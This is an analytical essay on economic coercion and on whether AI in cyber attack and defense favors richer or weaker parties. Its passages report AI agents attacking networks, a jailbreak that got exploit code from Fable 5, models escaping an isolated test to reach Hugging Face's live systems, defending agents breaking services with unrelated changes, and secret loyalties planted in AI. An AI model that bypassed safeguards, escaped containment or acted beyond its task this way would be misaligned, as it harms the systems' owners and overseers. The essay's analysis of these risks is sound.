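Hirschman wrote about trade between pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, examines networks that connect many countries at once, such as those that carry payments and internet traffic. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone wants to join the system that everyone else uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone whose business passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

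SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 financial institutions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury demanded its records and used them to trace the financing of terrorism. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union forbade SWIFT to serve sanctioned Iranian banks. Iran's exports of crude oil fell by about half between 2011 and 2013. Iran signed an interim agreement to limit its nuclear program in November 2013 and a fuller one in 2015.

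An EU oil embargo and American penalties on foreign buyers took effect at about the same time, so the loss of SWIFT access explains only part of the fall in exports. Iran also kept much of its nuclear program. But the sanctions clearly hurt the country, and its mountains and missiles could not protect its banks from them.

Even rich allies of the United States have struggled to get around these chokepoints. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions. European governments opposed him, but SWIFT cut off Iranian banks again that November. Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, their own channel for trade with Iran. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

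A government needs more than wealth to do this. Farrell and Newman stress that it needs authority over the hub, as well as domestic institutions that let it use that authority. A country with a large economy but no hubs has much less of this power. Repeated use of a hub also encourages others to build alternatives, and China and Russia have both developed their own payment systems.

### Major states, small states and people

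The record of economic sanctions broadly supports Jervis's view that nonmilitary instruments rarely threaten the vital interests of a major state. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 115 cases and counted 40 as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 and accepted only five, because he thought force or some other cause explained most of the rest. Both counts probably understate how often coercion works, since a government that gives in to the threat of sanctions never comes under them.

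For small states, the outcome of economic pressure seems to depend on whether they can trade with another country instead. Nepal is landlocked and bought all its fuel through India, whose economy was more than eighty times as large. In September 2015, after Nepal adopted a constitution that India disliked, trucks stopped crossing the border. India denied imposing a blockade and blamed protests on the Nepalese side of the border. Nepal ran short of fuel and medicine for months, and in January 2016 it amended the constitution. Protesters in Nepal had also demanded changes, so India's pressure was not the only reason.

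Qatar held out in a similar position. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border, which had carried about 40 percent of its food, and joined three other countries in demanding that Qatar shut down the broadcaster Al Jazeera and change its foreign policy. Qatar flew in dairy cows, bought food from Turkey and Iran, and drew on one of the world's largest state investment funds, wealth that few small states have. Al Jazeera stayed on the air, and the border reopened in January 2021.

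Lithuania has shown that a country of under 3 million people can prepare for this kind of pressure at a reasonable cost. The Russian company Gazprom was once its only supplier of natural gas and charged it some of the highest prices in Europe. Lithuania leased a floating terminal, the *Independence*, that could receive gas by ship from anywhere. Gazprom cut its price by about a fifth in May 2014, several months before the terminal opened. Spare suppliers and stockpiles protect a country's trade as fortifications protect its border, but a government has to pay for them separately.

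People are much easier to coerce than states. Jervis observes that states are less vulnerable physically than individuals would be without a government, and the same is true financially. A country can lose a tenth of its income and keep functioning, while a person who loses a bank account may be unable to pay the rent. In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Guillou told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel website had canceled his booking for a hotel in France. He lived in Europe, was in no physical danger from the American government, and could encrypt every message he sent, but none of this protected him from the sanctions.

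### What a richer side can buy

A rich state can also get its way by offering money. Between 2016 and early 2024, ten of the 22 governments that recognized Taiwan switched to China. Taiwan's government said Honduras had asked it for nearly $2.5 billion before switching in 2023. The switches left Taiwan with fewer governments to speak for it at the United Nations, where it has no seat, even though they did not make the island easier to invade.

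A stronger state can pay voters as well as governments. Moldovan police said that about 130,000 people received some $15 million from Russia in September 2024 through a network run by the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor, who denied buying votes. The next month, Moldova's referendum on making EU membership a constitutional goal passed with just over 50 percent of the vote. If the police were right, Russia spent less than the price of four Patriot missiles and came close to changing the country's direction.

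A weaker side can also lose when nobody is trying to influence it. In July 2022 a Pakistani state company invited bids to supply ten cargoes of liquefied natural gas and received none, because European buyers were paying more to replace Russian gas. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not protect it from being outbid, and it had power cuts that summer.

A defensive advantage gives a small state very little influence of this sort, though it lets the government refuse some demands, such as one for a military base, without fearing an invasion. If the advantage also cut the cost of holding the border from 6 percent of the state's income to 2 percent, the state would have another $2 billion a year to spend on aid, embassies and spare gas terminals, but its rival could match that with 0.2 percent of its own income.

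## AI in cyber attack and defense, and which defenders gain

A hospital in a country that no army threatens may still face cyber attacks from far stronger opponents, such as a foreign government's hackers or a well-organized criminal gang. Encryption can keep a stolen file unreadable, but it does not stop an intruder from shutting the hospital down. AI now does much of the work of breaking into computer systems and of protecting them, so it lowers costs for both sides. Whether a weaker defender ends up safer depends on how much of the savings on defense it can use.

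### Why attackers seem to have the advantage

People usually argue that offense wins in software because an attacker needs only one way in, while the defender has to guard everything. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and each has a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw that an outsider can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one computer has such a flaw is 63 percent. An attacker also loses little from a failed attempt, and a program that works against one company often works against others.

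But intruders usually want something beyond the first computer they enter, such as customer records, and may have to pass through several other machines to reach it. If that takes ten steps and the company has a 20 percent chance of noticing each one, the intruder has only an 11 percent chance of finishing unseen. Unlike a state, which has to defend the border it has, the defender of a network also decides which machines to connect and what activity to record.

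Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that cyberspace has no single balance, and that costs depend mainly on how well each organization creates and manages complicated technology. In her view, attackers succeed so often mostly because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers have simpler goals. She estimated that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Woodward and Rogoyski apply her argument to AI in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) and suggest that well-resourced defenders may gain while others fall further behind.

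### The price of an attempted break-in

In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published figures on how well public AI models could attack a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in eighteen months the best models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and that a full attempt cost about £65. No model completed the whole attack. The models did badly when they had to manage several processes at once, and their activity was fairly easy to detect.

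Models were finishing similar attacks within months. In July the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest American models, which users can reach only through the developer, averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven times in ten.

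The gap was wider when the testers asked models to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. They used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The strongest closed models gained the ability to run any program in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have had more trouble getting the same help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

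The simulated network had no alarms and no staff watching it, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. It was closer to a small company with poor security than to a large bank. AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a foothold.

Defenders who can use the best closed models get a head start over attackers who rely on open ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. That is long enough for a software company to search its code and fix the flaws it finds, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its records system gains little from it. Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic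 models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that got less far. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with either Anthropic model.

Real attackers have used AI in much the same way. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work in attacks on about thirty organizations. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing updates, which careful organizations had already fixed.

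### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI has also made it cheap to find flaws before attackers do. The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. Planted flaws make scoring possible but may be easier to find than real ones. The teams also did not have to install their repairs on a working system.

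In a British government pilot on real services, teams from nine government organizations used AI models to search their own published code in weekly sessions over a month. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, though the teams already knew about some of them. They fixed all the critical findings. The £13,000 excludes the cost of staff, including specialists from AISI and the NCSC, who had to sort real problems from false alarms. Since the code was public, an attacker could have run the same search at a similar price, but the organizations had people ready to make repairs.

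Volunteers who maintain open-source programs have much less help. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models to look for flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings by early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had come since September.

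The repair rate of 0.6 percent is so low largely because most of the findings had not yet reached anyone who could repair them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in September, of which Anthropic had reported 2,096 to maintainers. The maintainers had fixed 202, or nearly 10 percent of what they had received. The count also misses many repairs because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, it covers only open-source software. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The slow progress on record is therefore that of open-source maintainers, the defenders with the fewest staff.

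Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real before a maintainer can repair it. The small team behind curl, a program that moves data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. AI can also write the repair, but someone has to check it. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a researcher whose study found that about half of the AI-written repairs it examined failed.

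So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that AI has found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's figures in July, and by November VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly registered flaws credited to Anthropic. These figures include only attacks that somebody noticed. The flaws may be worse than average, since Google found that those discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*).

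### Why a repair does not protect everyone

When a software company publishes a fix, anyone can compare the new code with the old and see where the flaw was. The fix makes users who install it safer but leaves those who wait in more danger than before. AI lets attackers make this comparison faster. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how one of its two authors used a 2024 model and public information to exploit several serious known flaws within hours.

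Suppose that every 30 days, half of the users who have not yet installed the patch for a software flaw do so. If attackers need 60 days to work out how to use the flaw, 25 percent of users are still exposed when the attacks begin. If attackers need one day, 98 percent are still exposed, even though users install the patch at the same rate.

Even 60 days has often been too short. Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, but the attack still locked hundreds of thousands of computers, caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. According to a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

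The credit agency Equifax had money and a security department but still failed to patch all its systems. In March 2017 the US government warned it about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its updates and keep an accurate list of its systems, but it had not finished the work.

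Some users cannot install a repair themselves. In 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in software that secures internet connections. Website owners could install the repair quickly, but the same software was inside industrial controllers and network equipment. Owners of that equipment had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to adapt and test the repair. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their customers never received a repair.

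AI could help with part of this. Murphy and Stone think a program that continuously listed every machine and its software would probably have found Equifax's forgotten server. But every organization's systems are different, so somebody has to connect such a program to them and keep it working. The organizations with the most forgotten machines tend to have the fewest people to do this.

### Defending a system while people use it

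A defender can make a system safe from attack by switching it off, so a fair test has to require that the system keep working. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran such a test in 23 matches on a site where hackers practice. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical machines with the same security flaws. Each team had one AI agent attacking the other team's machine and one defending its own, which gave 46 attempts at each task. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

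| Outcome | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when repairing one flaw counted as success. When defenders also had to keep services running, attackers led by about 4 percentage points, and when defenders had to keep every intruder out as well, attackers led by 13. Neither lead was statistically significant, but 46 attempts are too few to show that the two sides were equal. The 4-point result is compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers.

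The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, which took services down. A successful attack decided only three of the eleven matches that had a winner. The team with less downtime won the other eight. A company that used such an agent to defend its payment system might lose more from the outages the agent caused than from attacks.

The conditions also favored the defender. Each defending agent had full control of one machine, while the attacker knew only its address. The service had no customers, and nobody needed a manager's permission to restart it. A large technology firm can come close to these conditions, but a hospital with twenty-year-old scheduling software cannot. The 15-minute limit probably also stopped some attacks halfway. Both sides would do better with today's models.

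Models have been weaker at noticing an intruder who is already inside. Security Today (2026) reported a test by Simbian, a security company, in which 11 models searched records of network activity for signs of an attack. None passed, and the best found 46 percent of the evidence on average. The test was in April, and Simbian has an interest in showing that models need help. Murphy and Stone expect that, with adequate investment, defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage in detection, because they control their own networks and can record everything that happens there.

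Companies that use AI and automation extensively in security already report lower breach costs, by more than $2 million per breach in an IBM survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Some of that difference probably reflects better management, since well-run firms are more likely to buy such tools.

### Rewriting code and proving it correct

A defender can remove a whole class of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. Many serious flaws occur because older programming languages such as C let a program read or change memory it should not touch. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Google reported that such mistakes fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, as it wrote more of its new code in safer languages.

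AI could translate the old code too, though Murphy and Stone noted in 2025 that models were much worse at reworking existing programs than at writing new ones. Models have improved since, but an organization still has to test the translated program before relying on it. AI also makes new software easier to write, including for people who cannot judge whether it is safe, so the total number of flaws may not fall even if there are fewer per line.

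The most ambitious approach is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says. If the proof rules out a certain kind of flaw, even an attacker with twenty times the defender's budget won't find one, so security against attacks that need such a flaw doesn't depend on relative power.

Formal verification has taken a great deal of labor. In 2009, Australian researchers finished a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C. AI suits this work unusually well because a computer checks every step, so a mistake by the model wastes time but does not make a faulty program look safe.

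A proof covers only what somebody thought to specify, however. If the specification omits the rule that nurses must not see the payroll, a proven program may show it to them. A proof also does not help if an employee gives a password to a caller claiming to be from the IT department. Most organizations have no written specification for their old software, so somebody would have to work out what it is supposed to do before AI could prove anything about it. Large software companies will probably benefit first, followed by the customers who install their products.

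### Organizations that attackers used to ignore

Murphy and Stone argue that people debating whether AI favors offense or defense overlook most organizations, because they assume that defenders spend more when the threat grows. Large technology firms do, but many others are what they call trailing-edge organizations, with few security staff, old systems and slow adoption of new defenses. These organizations have been fairly safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better uses for their time.

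Suppose a criminal gang has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a small company that would pay a $20,000 ransom. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If the attempt takes $3,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the gang leaves the company alone. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $100, the gang attacks, even though the company's defenses haven't changed. To make the attack unprofitable again, the company would have to cut the gang's chance of success to below 0.5 percent.

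AI also lets people with little training attempt attacks, and makes it harder for the police to identify attackers by their habits and reused code. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, mention the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, which took place in July 2026. They think the technology favors attackers in the short term but may eventually give more people access to good defensive practice.

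Murphy and Stone think it would be a mistake for managers to wait until attacks increase before spending money on security, because many organizations would then try to hire from the same small pool of specialists at once. Repairing years of neglect also takes a long time. Equifax had been trying to modernize its security for two years before it was attacked. Much of the damage from an attack falls on customers, so even a company that decides sensibly for itself may spend too little.

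Their argument may be weakest on the attacker's income. Breaking in is only one of a criminal's costs, and AI does not reduce the cost of negotiating a ransom or hiding the money by as much. WannaCry collected only about $250,000, roughly a dollar for each computer it infected. Small victims may therefore be less profitable for gangs than the $100 attempt suggests. But WannaCry caused thousands of times more damage than it earned, so low profits would not necessarily keep the harm small.

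### Many ways in and shared warnings

An organization with many separate systems has more to defend, and Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, offers a formula for how much this matters. The arms-race ratio, R, compares how much a little more AI on the attacker's side raises the chance of a break-in with how much a little more on the defender's side lowers it. Defense has the edge when R is below 1. Before either side has invested, the ratio is:

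R = α × N^ρ / [δ × s × (1 + γ × (N − 1))]

Here α is how much AI adds to attacks, N is the number of separate systems an attacker can try, δ is how effective the defender's AI is, and s is how much information about possible attacks the defender can process. The parameter ρ determines how thinly that capacity spreads as N grows, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (each system gets an equal share of a fixed total). The parameter γ is how much a warning from one system helps protect the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

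The table uses invented values, with α at 1, δ × s at 4 and ρ at 1.

| Number of systems | R if warnings are not shared (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | R if warnings are fully shared (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With one system, the defender has a comfortable advantage. With 100 systems and no sharing, the attacker's marginal effort is 25 times as effective as the defender's. But if a suspicious log-in on one system fully alerts the other 99, R is the same as with one system. Even if sharing is only half as effective, R stays at about 0.5.

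The defender's edge can still shrink during the contest, because deploying a good detection system gives attackers a reason to develop AI that evades it. Bono calls the system's resulting loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. R rises as the defender invests, because the attacker then has more defense to undermine.

Bono argues more informally that organizations spend their security money in the wrong places. A company that improves its own defenses may only send the attacker to a neighbor. Sharing warnings helps everyone, but companies share too little because each gets only a small part of the benefit from what it contributes. This is fairly encouraging for weak defenders, because a service that protects 10,000 shops may recognize an odd email as part of a campaign when a single shop would learn almost nothing from it.

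The model has not been fitted to real attacks, so nobody knows where actual organizations fall in the table. Bono also acknowledges that sharing warnings does little to stop the first break-in when attackers come through a trusted supplier, and that an attacker who badly wants a particular target may respond by switching to a simpler attack that sets off fewer alarms.

### Whether protection spreads to those who cannot build it

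Small organizations already benefit when someone else fixes the common software they use, and AI can find the flaws sooner. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. Until then only attackers had known about the flaw, and the discovery allowed it to be fixed before they used it.

Free tools spread protection less well than a repair like this one, because someone has to use them. The finalists in DARPA's contest published their systems, and Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists Early Warning, a free service the British government offers businesses. A firm with no technical staff may not know what to do with a warning, and even Equifax, which had technical staff, acted on only part of the one it got. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting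 AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts made a similar point about Anthropic's decision in October to let more defenders use its models.

Automatic updates remove this step and probably do more for small organizations than any free tool. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airlines. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. These are good reasons to test updates on a few machines first, but a business with one part-time technician is still usually safer installing them at once.

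Shared services go further by giving many weak defenders the protection of a strong one. If a good security team costs $1 million a year, no small business can afford one alone, but 1,000 of them can share one for $1,000 each. A small firm can also move its email and files to a large provider, which then installs security fixes itself. Small states have no close equivalent, because they can form alliances but cannot move their territory inside a stronger country's defenses. The NCSC hopes to extend the idea with AI agents that find weaknesses and contain attacks across the country, though Futurescot describes this as a vision for the future.

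The customers then depend on the provider's security. Hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023, and a US government review called the company's security culture "inadequate". Even a well-run provider protects only what its customers have moved to its service, and a factory's old control software stays in the factory. The provider also cannot detect a thief who has the right password and uses it in an ordinary way.

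### Large firms, small organizations and individuals

Large firms with good security teams are most likely to gain. They can search their code for flaws before releasing it, prove the most important parts correct and use their own records to train systems that detect intruders. But technical skill does not guarantee safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test OpenAI believed was isolated, had found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whatever their budgets, large firms that run their systems as Equifax did in 2017 will probably lose ground.

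Small organizations will probably face more attacks over the next few years, and how much they suffer may depend less on their size than on which systems they run themselves. A shop with ten employees that keeps everything with a large provider has little to repair. A regional hospital with 5,000 employees is much richer, but it may have hundreds of old machines that it cannot update without interrupting treatment. The hospital is worse off because it has too many systems to hand over and too few specialists to look after them, and criminals know that it cannot stay closed for long.

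Most individuals get a good deal of protection without doing anything, because their phones and browsers update themselves. How long a phone receives updates depends partly on its price. Google and Samsung promise seven years for their most expensive models, while many cheap phones get far fewer. People whom a government or a gang has singled out still face attackers who will pay for a flaw that nobody has fixed.

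Everyone's security depends partly on computers that other people control. Equifax lost the records of 148 million Americans, most of whom had never chosen to be its customers. Updating all their own devices on the day a fix came out would not have protected them, because the flaw was on Equifax's server.

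## Whether AI favors the richer side

People who expect AI to widen the gap between strong and weak usually rely on one or more of four claims. The first is that money buys computing power, which makes AI more capable. The second is that machines can replace the soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise refuse an order. The third is that a short lead may be enough to win before defenses spread. The fourth is that weaker parties may have to get their AI defenses from stronger ones. The United States and China control most of the computers that run the best AI models, so a small state that defends itself with those models depends on machines in another country.

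### What computing power costs

The two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier models, according to a 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. They also produced all fifty of the top-ranked models.

A cluster of 100,000 AI processors, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. That is 6 to 10 percent of annual income for the small state with a $50 billion economy, and at most half a percent for its $1 trillion rival. A one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion, which is nearly 80 percent of the small state's annual income and nearly 4 percent of its rival's. Even in Britain, which is far richer than the small state, the Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

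The richer side can use its extra processors to train a better model or to run more copies of the same one. A government that can afford 20,000 AI agents to search its rival's software will probably find more flaws than a government that can afford 1,000.

The best objection to the claim that AI favors the richer side is that any given level of capability soon gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level about every eight months. Suppose a richer rival spends twenty times as much on training as a small state, and both know the same methods. The small state can match the rival's present model after a little over four halvings, which take just under three years. Cheaper processors would shorten the wait. But the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the rival's spending grew that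 much next year and the small state's did not, the small state would then need about four years to match the rival's newest model.

Copying a model is much faster than training one. By AISI's estimate, a state that downloaded an open-weight model instead of building its own was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber attack.

How much a lag matters depends on the task. If a program has ten flaws, a model that can find all ten protects it as well as a model three years more advanced. Woodward and Rogoyski call trailing capability "a floor, not parity", but they think much defensive work, such as reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first, does not need a frontier model. A lag matters more for catching intruders, who may be using newer models to avoid detection.

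### Orders that nobody can refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many moved slowly and avoided using force, and within hours lawmakers had gathered inside and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Developers could build in a secret loyalty that no test detects and that appears only after an army has deployed the system. A few people with exclusive access to the best models could also use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might stop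 them.

No government yet has an army that needs no human soldiers, so the evidence is mostly about how much past rulers needed other people. If Andreski was right that rulers who need many soldiers have to give them something in return, a ruler with such an army could keep what other rulers have had to give up.

The same change could help a rich state conquer a poor one. Occupiers usually rely on local police and officials. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for the Germans. If cameras, AI analysts and armed robots could control a hostile population without such help, the prospect of resistance would deter fewer invaders. A government that loses machines instead of conscripts may also be willing to devote more of its income to an attack, and then the weaker side would need a higher B.

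Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards. Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup, auditors can look for secret loyalties, and governments can buy critical systems from several independent suppliers so that nobody controls them all. A company can also refuse a government's request, as Anthropic did when it would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". Such a refusal is a real obstacle only if other developers refuse too.

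These safeguards do more to protect citizens from their own rulers than to protect one country from another. A robot that always obeys its country's laws will still invade a neighbor if the order to invade is lawful.

### Winning before defenses spread

Glaser and Kaufmann point out that an innovation can affect the offense-defense balance differently when only one side has it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so it could threaten other countries with them, and those countries had no bombs of their own to deter it. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate, such weapons helped keep both countries safe.

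The atomic monopoly is also a reason to doubt that a lead is always decisive. The United States did not use it to conquer anyone, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite it. At the time the United States had only a few dozen bombs, and its leaders did not want another war.

A lead in AI might be easier to use, because a software update can reach thousands of existing drones overnight. Suppose the rival outspends the small state four to one and B is normally 6, so the small state is safe. The rival then invents a way of coordinating drones that cuts B to 3, and the small state needs 18 months to develop a countermeasure. If the rival must first spend two years building new drones and the small state notices at once, the countermeasure is ready in time. If the method works on drones the rival already owns, the small state is exposed for 18 months.

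Open models lag only briefly behind the leading models in cyber attack, which suggests that a lead in software may not last through most wars. But comparisons of public models leave out the models that developers keep to themselves or share only with chosen customers. And if AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI, the leader could pull further ahead.

Rivals might also act before one side pulls ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one of them dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state could start by secretly spoiling a rival's training run, then attack the power supply of its data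 centers, and finally bomb the buildings. If every government expected such attacks, none would try to race ahead.

Jason Ross Arnold replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the threat works only if governments can see how close their rivals are to superintelligence, which is hard to do. A government may miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and start a war over it. A breakthrough might also come from a better method rather than a bigger data center, leaving no obvious building to attack. Even successful sabotage may only delay a project, as repeated attacks on nuclear programs have sometimes done.

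Hendrycks and his coauthors were writing mainly about great powers, and their proposal would do less for a small state. It might stop the United States or China from dominating everyone, but either could still threaten a small country with weapons far weaker than dominance would require. The small state could perhaps use cheap drones to threaten its rival's data centers, which are large and cannot move. But its own computing power might all be in one building, which would be an easy target and would have cost a large part of the state's annual income.

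### How two models disappeared for three weeks

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, for defending software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. With those prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

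On June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. According to a law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed on.

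Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit, though it had an obvious interest in that result. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

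The order's legal basis was doubtful. One of the rules it cited covers military intelligence agencies in a few countries, such as China and Russia, while the order applied to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the model itself. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 under which remote use of software was not an export. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued. In July the head of the department's export control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

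Access came back in stages, starting with American organizations. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted by Axios, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again.

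Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give government testers early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

The direct harm was probably modest, because Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks and users could switch to slightly weaker models. Still, three weeks is a long time during an attack. The order in which access returned is also worrying for a weak state. A listed American company could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its software while a hospital in an allied country could not, and no treaty or contract entitled the hospital to be on the list.

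Woodward and Rogoyski see the order as closing a chokepoint of the kind Farrell and Newman described. They concede that it may be an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked once. There is some evidence for this. On June 26, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI.

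A government that controls access can also ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates got American help with a huge data center campus, but had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A country whose power grid already depended on American models would find the same demand harder to refuse.

### What a small or middle power can control

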